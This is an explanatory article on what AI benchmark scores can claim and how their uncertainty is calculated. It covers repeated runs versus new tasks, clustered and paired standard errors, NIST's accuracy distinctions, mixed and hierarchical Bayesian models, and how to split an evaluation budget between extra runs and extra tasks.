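# What AI Capability Scores Show: Benchmark Results, Repeated Runs and New Tasks

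## What can a benchmark score be a claim about?

A benchmark is a fixed list of tasks on which developers and researchers test AI models. A task is one question or problem, such as a maths exercise, a software bug to fix or a multiple-choice chemistry question. A run is one attempt by a model at one task. A program, a person or another model grades the run, usually as a pass or a fail, and the score is the share of passes. Developers publish scores when they release a model, and leaderboards rank models by them. Safety teams use them to judge whether a model has become capable enough to need extra safeguards.

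When a model has tried each task once, people use the sentence "the model scored 70% on 100 tasks" to make three different claims.

A benchmark score can simply record that the model passed 70 of the 100 tasks on that occasion. This is a benchmark claim. It covers only runs that have already taken place, so unless there was a mistake in the grading or bookkeeping, it is true and will stay true regardless of how the model does on new runs or new tasks.

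A score can also be a repeated-run claim, a prediction of how the model would do if it tried the same 100 tasks again. Some passes would turn into fails and some fails into passes, so the new score might come out at 68% or 73%.

The speaker may instead mean that the model can do about 70% of tasks like these, including tasks it hasn't been given. For this new-task claim, repeating the evaluation would mean collecting another 100 tasks from the same source.

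Statisticians call each item they draw, and could draw more of, a sampling unit. A benchmark claim has no sampling unit. For a repeated-run claim the unit is the run, and for a new-task claim it is the task, or the whole group when tasks come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the example of MGSM, a set of grade-school maths questions in many languages. Its 2,500 questions are translations of only 250 problems, so the sample size for a claim about new problems is 250.

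Most people who quote a score mean it as a claim about new tasks, whether or not they have evidence for it. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Validity*, a chapter of a textbook on measuring AI, uses the example of a model that answered 430 of 500 questions and says that "we almost never care about those particular items".

### A grid of tasks and runs

An invented benchmark of five tasks, each run four times, makes the difference visible. The question marks stand for results that nobody has.

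| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 | Run 4 | Run 5 (still to come) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | pass | pass | pass | pass | ? |
| Task 2 | pass | pass | pass | pass | ? |
| Task 3 | pass | fail | pass | pass | ? |
| Task 4 | fail | pass | pass | pass | ? |
| Task 5 | fail | fail | fail | fail | ? |
| Score on tasks 1–5 | 60% | 60% | 80% | 80% | ? |
| Task 6 (outside the benchmark) | ? | ? | ? | ? | ? |

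The benchmark claim is about the filled cells: 14 passes in 20 runs, or 70%.

The repeated-run claim is about the empty column, Run 5. The model has passed Tasks 1 and 2 in every run so far and has never passed Task 5. If that continues, the Run 5 score depends only on Tasks 3 and 4 and must be between 40% and 80%.

The grid is much less informative about the empty row. The twenty runs come from only five tasks, and Task 6 could turn out like Task 1 or like Task 5. An evaluator who added Runs 5 to 500 would know almost everything about the five tasks but would still have no results for Task 6.

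Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls the two sources of uncertainty prediction noise and data noise. Prediction noise comes from the model giving different answers to the same question, and data noise comes from using one set of questions rather than another, equally good set. Rerunning a fixed set cannot reveal data noise, so an analyst has to infer it from how much the model's success varies across the questions in that set.

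Wang also gives an example in which Model A answers 50 of 100 true-or-false questions correctly, Model B answers 52 of the same questions correctly, and each model repeats its own answers exactly on every run. B will therefore score higher on every rerun. But the result is almost no evidence that B would do better on other questions, because a score like A's would typically change by about five points on a fresh set of 100.

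Some evaluators leave cells of the grid empty on purpose to save money. In *Cost-Efficient LLM Evaluation*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) consider 880 coding tasks with five planned runs each, and fix the model version, settings and random seeds in advance. They want to know the average over exactly those 4,400 cells, but their budget pays for 1,100. A claim about that average is close to a benchmark claim. Running every cell would give the average exactly, so all the uncertainty comes from the skipped cells.

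### The basic statistical terms

The target quantity, which statisticians call the estimand, is the number an evaluator wants to estimate. For a repeated-run claim, it is the average score the model would get if it ran the same tasks over and over. For a new-task claim, it is the model's average score over the task population, the wider set of tasks the benchmark is supposed to represent. Miller describes this set as a hypothetical, infinite and unseen super-population.

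A claim about new tasks is only as clear as its description of those tasks. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, tested models on the most recent free public problems from LeetCode, a website of programming exercises. They concede that they chose these problems by date, not at random from a defined population, and that treating them as a sample is therefore an idealisation. Few benchmarks do better, so readers should be a little wary of claims about new tasks.

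Variance is the average squared distance of a set of results from their mean, so it measures how spread out they are. Between-task variance is how much the model's chance of success differs from task to task, as between Task 1 and Task 5 in the grid. Within-task variance is how much the result on a single task changes from run to run, as on Tasks 3 and 4.

The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and its target quantity over many repetitions of the sampling. The figure of five questions in Wang's example is a standard error. A confidence interval is a range around the estimate, built so that over repeated sampling it contains the target quantity a stated share of the time, usually 95%. A 95% interval typically extends about two standard errors on each side of the estimate.

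Both definitions contain the words "repeated sampling", and neither has a meaning until somebody has said what the repetition draws afresh. A score of 70% therefore has one standard error as a repeated-run claim and another, usually larger, as a new-task claim. As a benchmark claim it has no standard error at all. An error bar on a chart with no note of the sampling unit leaves the reader to guess which of these quantities it describes. (The formulas come in the next section.)

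### Why a model can pass a task and then fail it

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of a word. At each step, the model computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the software around it usually draws one at random according to those probabilities.

Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, give a toy example of a customer-support system choosing how to act on a complaint. It has a 64% chance of looking up the order, a 20% chance of passing the case to a human, a 14% chance of asking a question and a 2% chance of refusing the request. A setting called temperature controls how evenly the probability is spread across these actions. Halving the temperature raises the chance of looking up the order to 87%, and doubling it lowers that chance to 45%.

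Each drawn token becomes part of the text the model uses to compute the next one, so an early difference between runs can grow. An agent is a system in which a model takes actions with tools over many steps. There, a different token can lead to a different search or a different file being opened, so the two runs then have different information. Hydari and Iqbal add causes outside the model, such as a web page that has changed since the last run or a service that fails to respond in time.

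Zhou and colleagues measured how often this changes the grade. They gave 99 problems to 16 models, five times under each of two prompts, at a fairly low temperature of 0.3. On average across the models, 79.7% of problems got the same verdict on all five runs, and the rest got at least one pass and one fail. LeetCode's judging may account for a little of this variation, since it enforces time limits and can give different verdicts on identical code.

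Even at temperature zero, where the software always takes the most likely token, repeated runs of the same prompt often give different outputs. The AI company Thinking Machines Lab identified the main reason in 2025. Computers round numbers as they add them, so the order of the additions affects the last digits of the result. A provider's server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. Batch size depends on how busy the server is, which users can't see or control. *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026) explains that these small differences matter when the two most likely tokens are nearly tied, because they can then change which token ranks first.

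*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, from Thinking Machines, reports that a large open model produced 80 different texts when given the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City", and further differences followed. With software that kept the order of additions fixed, all 1,000 responses were identical. This software is slower. In a separate test on a smaller model, a batch of 1,000 requests took 42 seconds instead of 26.

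Batches are only one cause of differing answers. *Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) reports tests that sent every request alone, so other users could not affect the results. Answers still differed when the server reused stored work from earlier requests, a common way to save computation. When the researchers switched that storage off, the answers repeated token for token.

Differences in a model's output text don't necessarily change its score, but experiments have found that scores vary too. Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024), in *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, ran five models ten times on eight sets of tasks, under settings that should have removed all chance, and saw accuracy vary by up to 15%. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) reports up to 9% variation for one small reasoning model when only the number of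 chips, the type of chip and the batch size changed. Both figures are the worst cases observed, but they show that running a model at temperature zero does not turn a benchmark claim into a repeated-run claim.

A repeated-run claim also has to specify what the rerun holds fixed. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, another chapter of the same textbook, describes a hypothetical colleague who repeats an evaluation of ten models a day later and gets a different ranking. The colleague used a slightly different prompt, another random seed and some different graders. The evaluator has to define whether that counts as "the same tasks run again" before anyone can calculate an uncertainty.

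### NIST's "benchmark accuracy" and "generalized accuracy"

In February 2026 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (AI 800-3), which makes a similar distinction. Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) define benchmark accuracy as "performance conditioned on a fixed benchmark" and generalized accuracy as performance on all potential test items similar to those in the benchmark. A new-task claim is about generalized accuracy.

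Benchmark accuracy is harder to place. It most naturally means the model's long-run average over runs of the listed tasks, with the observed score as an estimate of it. That would make it a repeated-run claim, although the name suggests the observed score and so a benchmark claim. NIST's *New Report*, the web page that announced the publication, shows 95% confidence intervals around benchmark accuracy for a selection of models, and an observed score would need no interval because it is already known. The page also warns that the usual method, which takes the standard error from the spread of results across all the questions, makes these intervals too wide, as one would expect if the questions stay fixed and only the runs vary. On this reading, NIST's scheme has no name for the observed score itself.

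An example on NIST's page shows why a score can be a precise estimate for one claim and an imprecise one for another. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each of two sets of reasoning questions. On word problems about simple tables, the models were more consistent when a question was repeated, but their success varied more from question to question. On questions about whether an argument is logically valid, the pattern was reversed. Other things being equal, the score on the table problems would change less than the logic score if the same questions were rerun, and more if new questions were used.

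### Which claim a decision needs

A company that is choosing a model to buy wants to know how it will do on the company's own future work, hardly any of which is on a public benchmark. Miller imagines a buyer choosing between two models, "Galleon" and "Dreadnought", for coding and mathematical work. Galleon leads on one benchmark and Dreadnought on two. These results are clear as a record, but they don't settle which model to buy. The buyer needs a new-task claim about a population of tasks that resembles the job. A repeated-run claim is sometimes enough, however. Wang mentions the driving theory test with a published list of questions, where only the listed questions matter. A firm whose system handles the same few requests every day is in much the same position.

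A researcher who ranks models can write "Model A came out above Model B" as a record of the results, but "Model A is the better programmer" is a claim about programming tasks in general, which leaderboards often cannot support. When Zhou and colleagues allowed for the choice of problems, 12 of the 15 neighbouring pairs in their ranking of 16 models could not be reliably ordered. NIST notes that two models may differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. In that case, the models would probably keep their order if the same questions were rerun, but might not on a new set of questions.

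Safety teams use capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a developer or regulator requires added safeguards or other action. Cheng and colleagues describe the simplest rule for any pass mark, which is that an interval wholly above the mark supports a decision and an interval that crosses it leaves the matter undecided. The interval for a rerun of the listed tasks can lie above the mark while the interval for new tasks crosses it, so the team has to choose its claim before it looks at the interval. The bare record matters more to a safety team than to a buyer. If a model has carried out a dangerous task once, under realistic conditions and without help, then it can do that task, whatever the standard error. A record of failures is much less reassuring, because people who might misuse the model will not keep to the listed tasks.

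## How is the uncertainty of each claim calculated?

An evaluator can calculate the interval for a rerun and the interval for new tasks from the same table of passes and fails. The two calculations differ in which sources of variation they include. Miller applied this framework to language-model evaluation in 2024, using long-standing methods from survey statistics and experimental design.

### The two formulas

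Suppose a benchmark has N tasks and the model attempts each one R times. Task i has a pass rate pᵢ, the share of runs the model would pass if it kept trying that task indefinitely. The result of a single run (1 for a pass, 0 for a fail) is pᵢ plus a random error that averages zero over many runs.

The variance of one run is pᵢ(1 − pᵢ). It is zero for a task the model always passes or always fails, and it peaks at 0.25 when the model passes half the time. Averaging R independent runs divides this variance by R.

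The score is the average over all N tasks. The within-task variance, W, is the mean of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ) across the tasks. If the model runs the same tasks again, the variance of its score is W/(NR). Differences in difficulty between tasks don't add to this variance, because every rerun uses the same tasks.

For a new-task claim, each repetition uses N fresh tasks with their own pass rates. Let B be the between-task variance, meaning the variance of pass rates across the task population. The average of R runs on a randomly chosen task has variance B + W/R, so the average over N such tasks has variance (B + W/R)/N. R divides only W because running the same task more times doesn't reduce the variance between tasks. Miller's paper gives this formula for new tasks, and setting B to zero gives the formula for a rerun.

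For example, a benchmark of 100 tasks with ten runs each might have a mean score of 60%, with B = 0.16 and W = 0.08. For pass-or-fail results, B and W always sum to the mean times one minus the mean, which here is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. The standard error is the square root of the variance, and a 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side of the score.

| | Variance | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
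| Same tasks run again | W/(NR) = 0.00008 | 60% ± 1.8 points |
| New tasks | (B + W/R)/N = 0.00168 | 60% ± 8.0 points |
| All 1,000 runs pooled as if independent | (B + W)/(NR) = 0.00024 | 60% ± 3.0 points |

Pooling all 1,000 results is a common mistake, and it gives the wrong interval for both claims. A rerun would use the same 100 tasks, so its interval should not include between-task variance, and ±3.0 is too wide. The interval for new tasks should include that variance, but pooling divides it by 1,000 when there are only 100 tasks. For new tasks, ±3.0 is therefore far too narrow and would contain the model's true average over the task population only about 54% of the time, not 95%. An interval of ±3.0 would be right for a benchmark of 1,000 different tasks with one run each.

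Miller warns against pooling repeated answers to the same question. In *GYROval*, a benchmark of cultural values, Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026) call this mistake "sacrificial pseudoreplication", a term from experimental statistics.

### Estimating the variances from results

The evaluator has to estimate B and W, but for new tasks there is no need to estimate them separately. The evaluator can average the runs of each task, take the standard deviation of the N averages and divide it by √N. The result includes both sources of variation in the right proportions. Anthropic notes that Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's open-source evaluation software, calculates standard errors this way when a user asks for repeated runs.

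A repeated-run interval needs at least two runs of each task, because a single pass could come from a task the model always passes or from one it passes half the time. With only one run per task, the evaluator can still set an upper limit on the interval's width, since W cannot be larger than the mean score times (1 − the mean score). For 100 tasks and a score of 60%, that limit is ±9.6 points, the same as the interval for new tasks.

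In the grid of five tasks and four runs, which has a 70% score, only Tasks 3 and 4 gave mixed results. The variance among the four runs is 0.25 for each of these two tasks and zero for the others, so the estimate of W is 0.1 and the standard error for a rerun is about 7 points. The five task averages are 100%, 100%, 75%, 75% and 0%, which give a standard error of about 18 points for new tasks.

Miller advises against lowering the temperature to get rid of W. In his first example, the model's chance of answering a true-or-false question correctly is spread evenly between 0% and 100% across the questions, so B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. At temperature zero, the model always gives its more likely answer, so every pass rate becomes 0% or 100%. W falls to zero, but B rises to 1/4. The variance of a single run stays the same, and extra runs can no longer reduce it. In his second example, lowering the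 temperature also raises the average score from 67% to 75%, so the evaluator is no longer measuring the same thing.

For multiple-choice questions that the model answers without written reasoning, a better method is to use the model's probability for the correct letter as its score on the question. This removes W and leaves B unchanged.

### Tasks that share a source

Different tasks are also not always independent. DROP, a reading-comprehension test, has 9,622 questions about only 588 passages, so a model that misreads one passage will probably get several questions wrong.

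Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, a tool from the social sciences. For every pair of questions in the same group, the evaluator multiplies one question's distance from the overall mean by the other's. The evaluator then sums these products, counting each pair in both orders, divides the sum by the square of the total number of questions, and adds the result to the ordinary variance of the score. If a model tends to get questions in the same group right or wrong together, most of the products are positive and the standard error grows. If the results within groups are unrelated, the products roughly cancel out.

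Miller calculated both standard errors, in percentage points, for Anthropic models on three benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Questions | Groups | Ordinary | Clustered | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 passages | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 maths problems | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 passages | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

RACE-H is also a reading test, but it has only three or four questions per passage, while DROP has about 16. Group size affects the variance through what survey statisticians call the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of tasks in a group and ρ is the correlation between the results of two tasks from the same group. Grouping multiplies the variance by this factor.

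MGSM has ten translations of each problem, so m is 10, and a ratio of 1.88 between the standard errors implies a design effect of about 3.5 and a ρ of about 0.28. Its 2,500 questions therefore give about as precise a score as 700 unrelated questions would. This is more than the 250 distinct problems because ten translations show more reliably than one whether a model can solve a problem.

Repeated runs of one task also form a group, so treating them as independent by pooling makes the interval for new tasks too narrow. In the 100-task example, ρ is B/(B + W), or two-thirds, and the design effect is 1 + 9 × ⅔ = 7. Multiplying the pooled interval of ±3.04 points by √7 gives ±8.0, the correct interval for new tasks. A repeated-run claim needs no adjustment for shared passages if the runs are independent, because each rerun uses the same passages.

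*How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (Qiu, 2026) measured the effect of grouping by repeatedly drawing sets of tasks from a larger pool. One pool came from GSM-Symbolic, which turns school maths questions into templates and produces many variants of each. The standard deviation of a small maths model's score across draws was 2.7 points when 100 problems came from 100 templates and 9.2 points when they came from ten. The ordinary 95% interval was about 13.5 points wide in both cases, but it contained the score for the whole pool in 99% of draws from 100 templates and only 51% of draws from ten.

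Shared sources added less uncertainty on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming tasks from 12 code repositories. For a typical AI system, differences between repositories accounted for about 3% of the variance in results. The standard deviation of a 40-task score rose from 7.1 points when tasks were chosen at random to 9.0 points when they came from two repositories.

Corrections of this kind need a fair number of groups, and Didenko and colleagues cite a conventional minimum of about 50. Qiu tested a method that redraws whole groups at random from the evaluated set and recalculates the score each time. Its nominal 95% intervals contained the pool's score 85% of the time with ten maths templates and 53% with two code repositories. The intervals never contained the pool's score with one repository, because a single repository provides no information about how repositories differ.

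Qiu improved coverage by estimating ρ from separate data, such as the public results of ten other systems, and widening the ordinary interval to match. Coverage for average scores returned to between 93% and 98%. The method worked less well for the chance that at least one of 16 runs succeeds, where coverage was only 76% with ten templates.

Some benchmarks contain groups of related prompts that nobody has labelled. In *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2026) grouped prompts by similarity of meaning and estimated the number of groups from the results. On four sets of prompts designed to make a model misbehave, they found that the usual methods overstated the number of independent prompts by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6. Those figures depend on the strong assumption that all prompts in a group have the same pass rate. The method also gives every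 group equal weight, which changes the quantity being estimated. On one set, it moved a model's estimated rate from 31% to about 26%.

### Comparing two models on the same tasks

Miller's imaginary buyer, who has to choose between Galleon and Dreadnought, needs to know the uncertainty of the difference between their scores. If the models tried separate sets of tasks, the variance of the difference is the sum of the two scores' variances. If they tried the same tasks, the evaluator can subtract one model's result from the other's on each task and calculate the standard error of the mean difference. A task that is hard for both models lowers both results, so its difficulty mostly cancels out in the subtraction.

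When two models are tested on the same N tasks, the variance of the difference between their average scores is (V₁ + V₂ − 2C)/N. V₁ and V₂ are the variances of the two models' task results, and C is their covariance, which is positive when the models tend to do badly on the same tasks. If the variances are equal and the correlation is 0.5, using the same tasks for both models gives half the variance that separate sets of N tasks would.

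In his worked example, Miller reports a reduction of a third, from 1/6 to 1/9, but his formula gives 1/12. His advice that new benchmarks should have at least 1,000 questions depends on the 1/9 figure. With 1/12, his method requires about 730 questions for the same 80% chance of detecting a three-point gap.

In Miller's hypothetical results, Galleon leads Dreadnought by 2.5 points on the MATH benchmark, with a 95% interval from 1.2 to 3.8. Dreadnought leads by about three points on both a coding benchmark and MGSM, but both intervals include zero, so the buyer can trust only Galleon's lead.

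Pairing narrows the interval only for claims about new tasks. In a rerun, the tasks stay the same and the two models' random errors are unrelated, so their variances add. Suppose a second model scores 64% on the 100 tasks of the earlier example, also over ten runs and with roughly the same variances, and the two models' pass rates have a correlation of 0.8. Its four-point lead has a margin of ±2.5 points for a rerun. For new tasks, the margin is ±5.5 points with pairing and ±11.4 without it. The second model is therefore clearly ahead on these tasks but might not be ahead on new ones.

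A ranking involves many comparisons at once, so some gaps will look significant by chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) reanalysed the published scores of nine models on MMLU, a test with 14,042 multiple-choice questions. After a correction for the 36 possible pairs of models, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant. The largest of these three was 1.3 points.

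Only overall scores were public, so the test could not pair results by question, and Chandrahas therefore treats three as an upper limit on the number of uncertain gaps. That limit holds only if the questions are independent. Llewellyn and colleagues found that MMLU's world-history questions are strongly grouped by meaning, and adjusting for groups could make more of the gaps uncertain.

### NIST's three methods

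Keller and colleagues applied three methods to the results of 22 models on three benchmarks: GPQA-Diamond (difficult science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (mostly reasoning) and Global-MMLU Lite (questions in many languages). NIST shows the comparison for GPQA-Diamond. The methods gave similar accuracy estimates but intervals of very different widths.

| Method | Interval for benchmark accuracy | Interval for generalized accuracy |
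|---|---|---|
| Simple average | Too wide | Valid, and the widest |
| Regression-free | Valid, and much narrower | Valid, and somewhat narrower |
| Mixed model | Not shown | Narrowest, with extra assumptions |

The simple average's standard error includes the variance between tasks, so its interval suits generalized accuracy but is too wide for benchmark accuracy. The regression-free method uses several runs of each task to separate variation between tasks from variation between runs. In the 100-task example, the simple average with one run per task would have an interval of ±9.6 points. The regression-free method with ten runs per task would have intervals of ±1.8 points for benchmark accuracy and ±8.0 points for generalized accuracy.

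The 60% and 64% models above differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, which NIST warns can happen.

### What a mixed model assumes

The third method, a generalized linear mixed model, describes each pass or fail with an equation. A basic version for several models that all try the same tasks is:

result of model j on task i ~ Bernoulli(pᵢⱼ)

log(pᵢⱼ / (1 − pᵢⱼ)) = aⱼ + uᵢ

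uᵢ ~ Normal(0, σ²)

Here pᵢⱼ is the chance that model j passes task i, and a Bernoulli result is a single pass or fail with that chance of passing. The second line converts the chance to the logit scale, which has no upper or lower limit and on which 0 means 50% and 1 means about 73%. The number aⱼ is the ability of model j, and uᵢ is the easiness of task i. The last line assumes that easiness follows a bell curve with variance σ² across the task population. "Mixed" means that the abilities are treated as fixed and the task effects, uᵢ, as random.

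Other AI research also uses statistical models of this kind. *Beyond State-of-the-Art* (2026), on the environmental impact of AI, uses one to analyse language models that answered yes-or-no questions about 200 papers, with a random effect for each paper. *What Current AI Benchmarks Leave Unmeasured* (2026) includes a random effect for each prompt to account for repeated runs.

Once software has estimated the abilities and σ², the evaluator can calculate either kind of accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is the average of pᵢⱼ over the listed tasks. Generalized accuracy is the average over the whole bell curve of task easiness, including levels that no listed task has.

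The mixed model gives narrower intervals than the regression-free method because it makes more assumptions. The regression-free method makes no assumption about the distribution of pass rates and uses only one AI model's results at a time. The mixed model fixes the shape of the distribution in advance and estimates only its width, using results from all 22 AI models. The basic version also assumes that a task's easiness shifts every AI model's logit by the same amount, which fails if, say, one is unusually good at chemistry.

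Like the other methods, the mixed model treats the tasks as independent draws from the population. It cannot make an unrepresentative benchmark representative. (Whether a suitable population exists at all is a separate problem.)

An evaluator can check several of these assumptions:

- A plot of the estimated task effects will show whether they look like a single bell curve. NIST's plots for GPQA-Diamond show that chemistry questions were harder for the 22 models than physics or biology questions, which is a reason to try a separate term for subject.
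- The evaluator can generate artificial results from the fitted equation and compare them with the real ones. If the real results contain many more tasks that every model fails, the assumed shape is wrong.
- The estimates should be close to the regression-free ones. NIST found that they were when the mixed model was well specified, so a large gap would be a warning.

The task effects can also reveal faults in a benchmark. On GPQA-Diamond, they were only weakly related to the difficulty labels the question writers assigned. NIST suggests that different questions may be hard for people and for models, or that the labels may be inaccurate even for people.

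### Small benchmarks

The rule of 1.96 standard errors depends on the central limit theorem, under which the average of many independent results approximately follows a bell curve. With few results, the approximation can be poor. For the five-task grid, the rule gives an interval for new tasks from 34% to 106%, even though a score cannot exceed 100%.

Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, tested the rule by simulation. They drew 100 true pass rates at random between 0% and 100%, and for each rate they generated 200 artificial datasets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). With 100 questions, nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time, and coverage was worse for smaller sets. The 2.5-point shortfall at 100 questions is small compared with the errors from pooling or ignoring groups, but it adds to them.

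The rule fails most obviously when a score is 0% or 100%. If a model passes all 20 questions, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval runs from 100% to 100%. Bowyer and colleagues found intervals that collapsed like this in real results on benchmarks of 15 and 20 questions.

They recommend two replacement intervals for a single model's score on independent questions. The first is the Wilson interval, which dates from 1927. It pulls its centre towards 50% and always stays between 0% and 100%. For 20 passes out of 20, it runs from 84% to 100%. The second is a Bayesian interval. A Bayesian analysis starts with a prior, a statement of how plausible each value is before the results come in, and updates it with the data. If the prior treats all pass rates as equally plausible, the interval for 20 out of 20 is almost the same as Wilson's.

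Both formulas take a count of independent passes and fails. An evaluator who ran 20 questions ten times each and entered 200 results would repeat the pooling mistake.

In the simulations with grouped questions, Miller's clustered standard errors also gave too little coverage on small sets, and only a Bayesian model that included the groups reached the right coverage at every size. Results for paired comparisons were similar. However, the Bayesian methods had an advantage because they started from the same distributions that generated the artificial data. When Bowyer and colleagues changed those distributions, Bayesian coverage generally stayed at least as good as that of the standard rule.

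### Hierarchical Bayesian models

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025) present *HiBayES*, a framework from the UK AI Security Institute that accounts for grouping at every level of the analysis. Runs belong to tasks, tasks to a subject such as a coding benchmark, and subjects to a broad domain such as reasoning. Each level has its own average and spread. They criticise Miller's approach for needing at least 20 to 30 results per group, when a single task for an AI agent can cost hundreds of dollars to run.

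The method's main advantage for small evaluations is partial pooling, which moves the estimate for each group towards the average of similar groups, and moves it further when the group has few results. If a model passed both tasks on one subject but only about half the tasks on related subjects, its estimate for that subject would be below 100%. The method gives a range of plausible values for each group and for the overall average, without relying on a large-sample approximation.

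In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was given 1,257 coding tasks and 6,768 reasoning tasks, with estimated pass rates of 47% and 84%. An average over all the tasks would be about 78%, because most of them are reasoning tasks. The hierarchical model instead puts overall performance midway between the two domains, with an interval wide enough to span both. Its estimate is lower because it gives equal weight to domains instead of tasks, a choice that could also be made by simply averaging the two pass rates. The wide interval is more useful because it treats the domain as the sampling unit, and so reflects how little evidence two domains provide about performance in a third.

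The method makes hardly any difference within a single large benchmark. Luettgau and colleagues report an interval of 34% to 40% for one model on 1,000 coding tasks, and the ordinary formula gives the same interval. Their charts do not support their claim that conventional error bars are too narrow, because the charts compare bars of one standard error with 95% intervals, which would be about twice as wide in any case.

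Under their rule, two models are equivalent when one model's interval lies entirely inside the other's. This rule also needs care, because a model with few results can have an interval wide enough to contain the other model's.

A hierarchical model needs a prior for the spread between groups, and this choice can matter a great deal when there are few groups. In the Claude example, the prior puts about 95% of its weight on spreads below 0.2 on the logit scale, while the estimates for coding and reasoning are about 1.8 apart. Two domains contain too little information to outweigh this prior completely, so the width of the overall interval depends partly on it. The software's convergence checks can't detect this dependence because they test only whether the calculation has reached a stable result. The evaluator has to rerun the analysis with a wider prior and see how much the interval changes.

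## Does a score gain more from extra runs or from extra tasks?

A run on a new task supports a claim about new tasks better than another run on an old task does. But a new task usually costs more than a run because somebody has to write and check it, and if the difference is large enough, repeating old tasks is a better use of the money. If the claim is only about rerunning the listed tasks, extra runs are the only thing that helps, because the list is fixed.

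### The limit on what repetition can buy

The variance of a score for new tasks is (B + W/R)/N. Extra runs (R) reduce only the within-task term, W/R, while extra tasks (N) reduce the whole sum. Repeating runs can therefore remove at most W/(B + W) of a single run's variance, which is the within-task share.

Miller calculates the effect of extra runs when pass rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that B is 1/12 and W is 1/6. Compared with one run per task, two runs cut the variance by a third, four by half and six by five-ninths. Unlimited runs would cut it by two-thirds, which would make the confidence interval 42% narrower. Tripling the number of tasks, with one run each, would do the same. Miller advises against adding more runs once W/R is small compared with B.

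On many real benchmarks the limit is lower, because models pass or fail most tasks consistently.

### A measurement on 99 programming problems

Zhou and colleagues measured the limit in their LeetCode experiment. They ran 16 models five times on each problem with each of two prompts, one detailed and one short. They started with the 100 newest free problems on 22 March 2026 but dropped one because five requests to GPT-4.1 got no response. The other 99 problems produced 15,840 programs, which LeetCode's judge accepted or rejected.

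With the detailed prompt, GPT-4.1 scored 59.6%. If an analyst pools its 495 runs as if they were independent, the 95% interval is 8.6 points wide. The correct interval is 18.2 points wide for new problems and 4.1 points wide for the same problems. The other models showed the same pattern. The pooled interval was typically 2.05 times too narrow for new problems and 1.96 times too wide for a rerun. (These medians cover 14 models, since Zhou and colleagues could not hold the settings constant for o4-mini and one version of Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

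Only three of the 15 gaps between adjacent models in the ranking held for new problems, and all three were about seven points or more. The top three models scored 86.7%, 86.1% and 84.0%, and any of them could be the best.

More runs would not have helped much. Unlimited runs would narrow the interval for new problems by 14% for the median model and by 23% for the most variable one, Gemini 3 Flash. About 80% of problems got the same verdict on all five runs, so there is little variation for repeated runs to average out.

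The estimates for GPT-4.1 (B = 0.188 and W = 0.055) show what other designs would have achieved, if any added problems resembled the first 99:

| Design | Total runs | 95% margin, new problems | 95% margin, same problems rerun |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99 problems, 1 run each | 99 | ±9.7 points | ±4.6 points |
| 99 problems, 5 runs each | 495 | ±8.8 points | ±2.1 points |
| 99 problems, endless runs | no limit | ±8.5 points | 0 |
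| 198 problems, 1 run each | 198 | ±6.9 points | ±3.3 points |
| 495 problems, 1 run each | 495 | ±4.3 points | ±2.1 points |

Adding a second set of 99 problems would reduce the margin of error for new tasks more than any number of reruns of the first set. With a total of 495 runs, testing 495 problems once each gives half the margin of testing 99 problems five times each. The margin for a rerun of the same problems is equal in both designs because W/(NR) depends only on the total number of runs.

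The maximum could be higher than 23%. That estimate is based on 99 problems, and the 95% interval for Gemini 3 Flash's limit extends to about 34%. One of the excluded models, o4-mini, reached 31% with the short prompt.

Zhou and colleagues also note limits on how widely their results apply. They tested one benchmark at a temperature of 0.3, and they expect runs to vary more at the temperatures of 0.6 to 1.0 that are common in research on repeated attempts. Few of their problems were of medium difficulty for the models, and repeated runs would help more on a benchmark with more such problems. They also chose problems by date, which is another limitation.

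### When a new task costs more than a run

Suppose a new task costs c_t to write and check, and a run costs c_r. A benchmark of N tasks with R runs each then costs N(c_t + R·c_r). For a fixed budget, the variance for new tasks is proportional to

(B + W/R)(c_t + R·c_r)

Multiplied out, this has two terms that change with R. The term B·c_r·R grows with the number of runs, because money spent on runs buys fewer tasks. The term W·c_t/R shrinks, because the runs average out more noise. The sum is smallest when the two are equal, which gives Zhou and colleagues' formula for the best number of runs:

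R* = √((W/B) × (c_t/c_r))

If tasks are free, the formula gives a value below one and the evaluator should run each task once. On the LeetCode problems W/B was about 0.28, so five runs per problem would be best if a new problem cost as much as 88 runs. Zhou and colleagues calculate that repetition becomes worthwhile when a problem costs more than about 3.5 runs, where R* passes one. But runs come in whole numbers, and comparing one run with two shows that the second is worthwhile only when a new task costs more than 2B/W runs, or about seven here.

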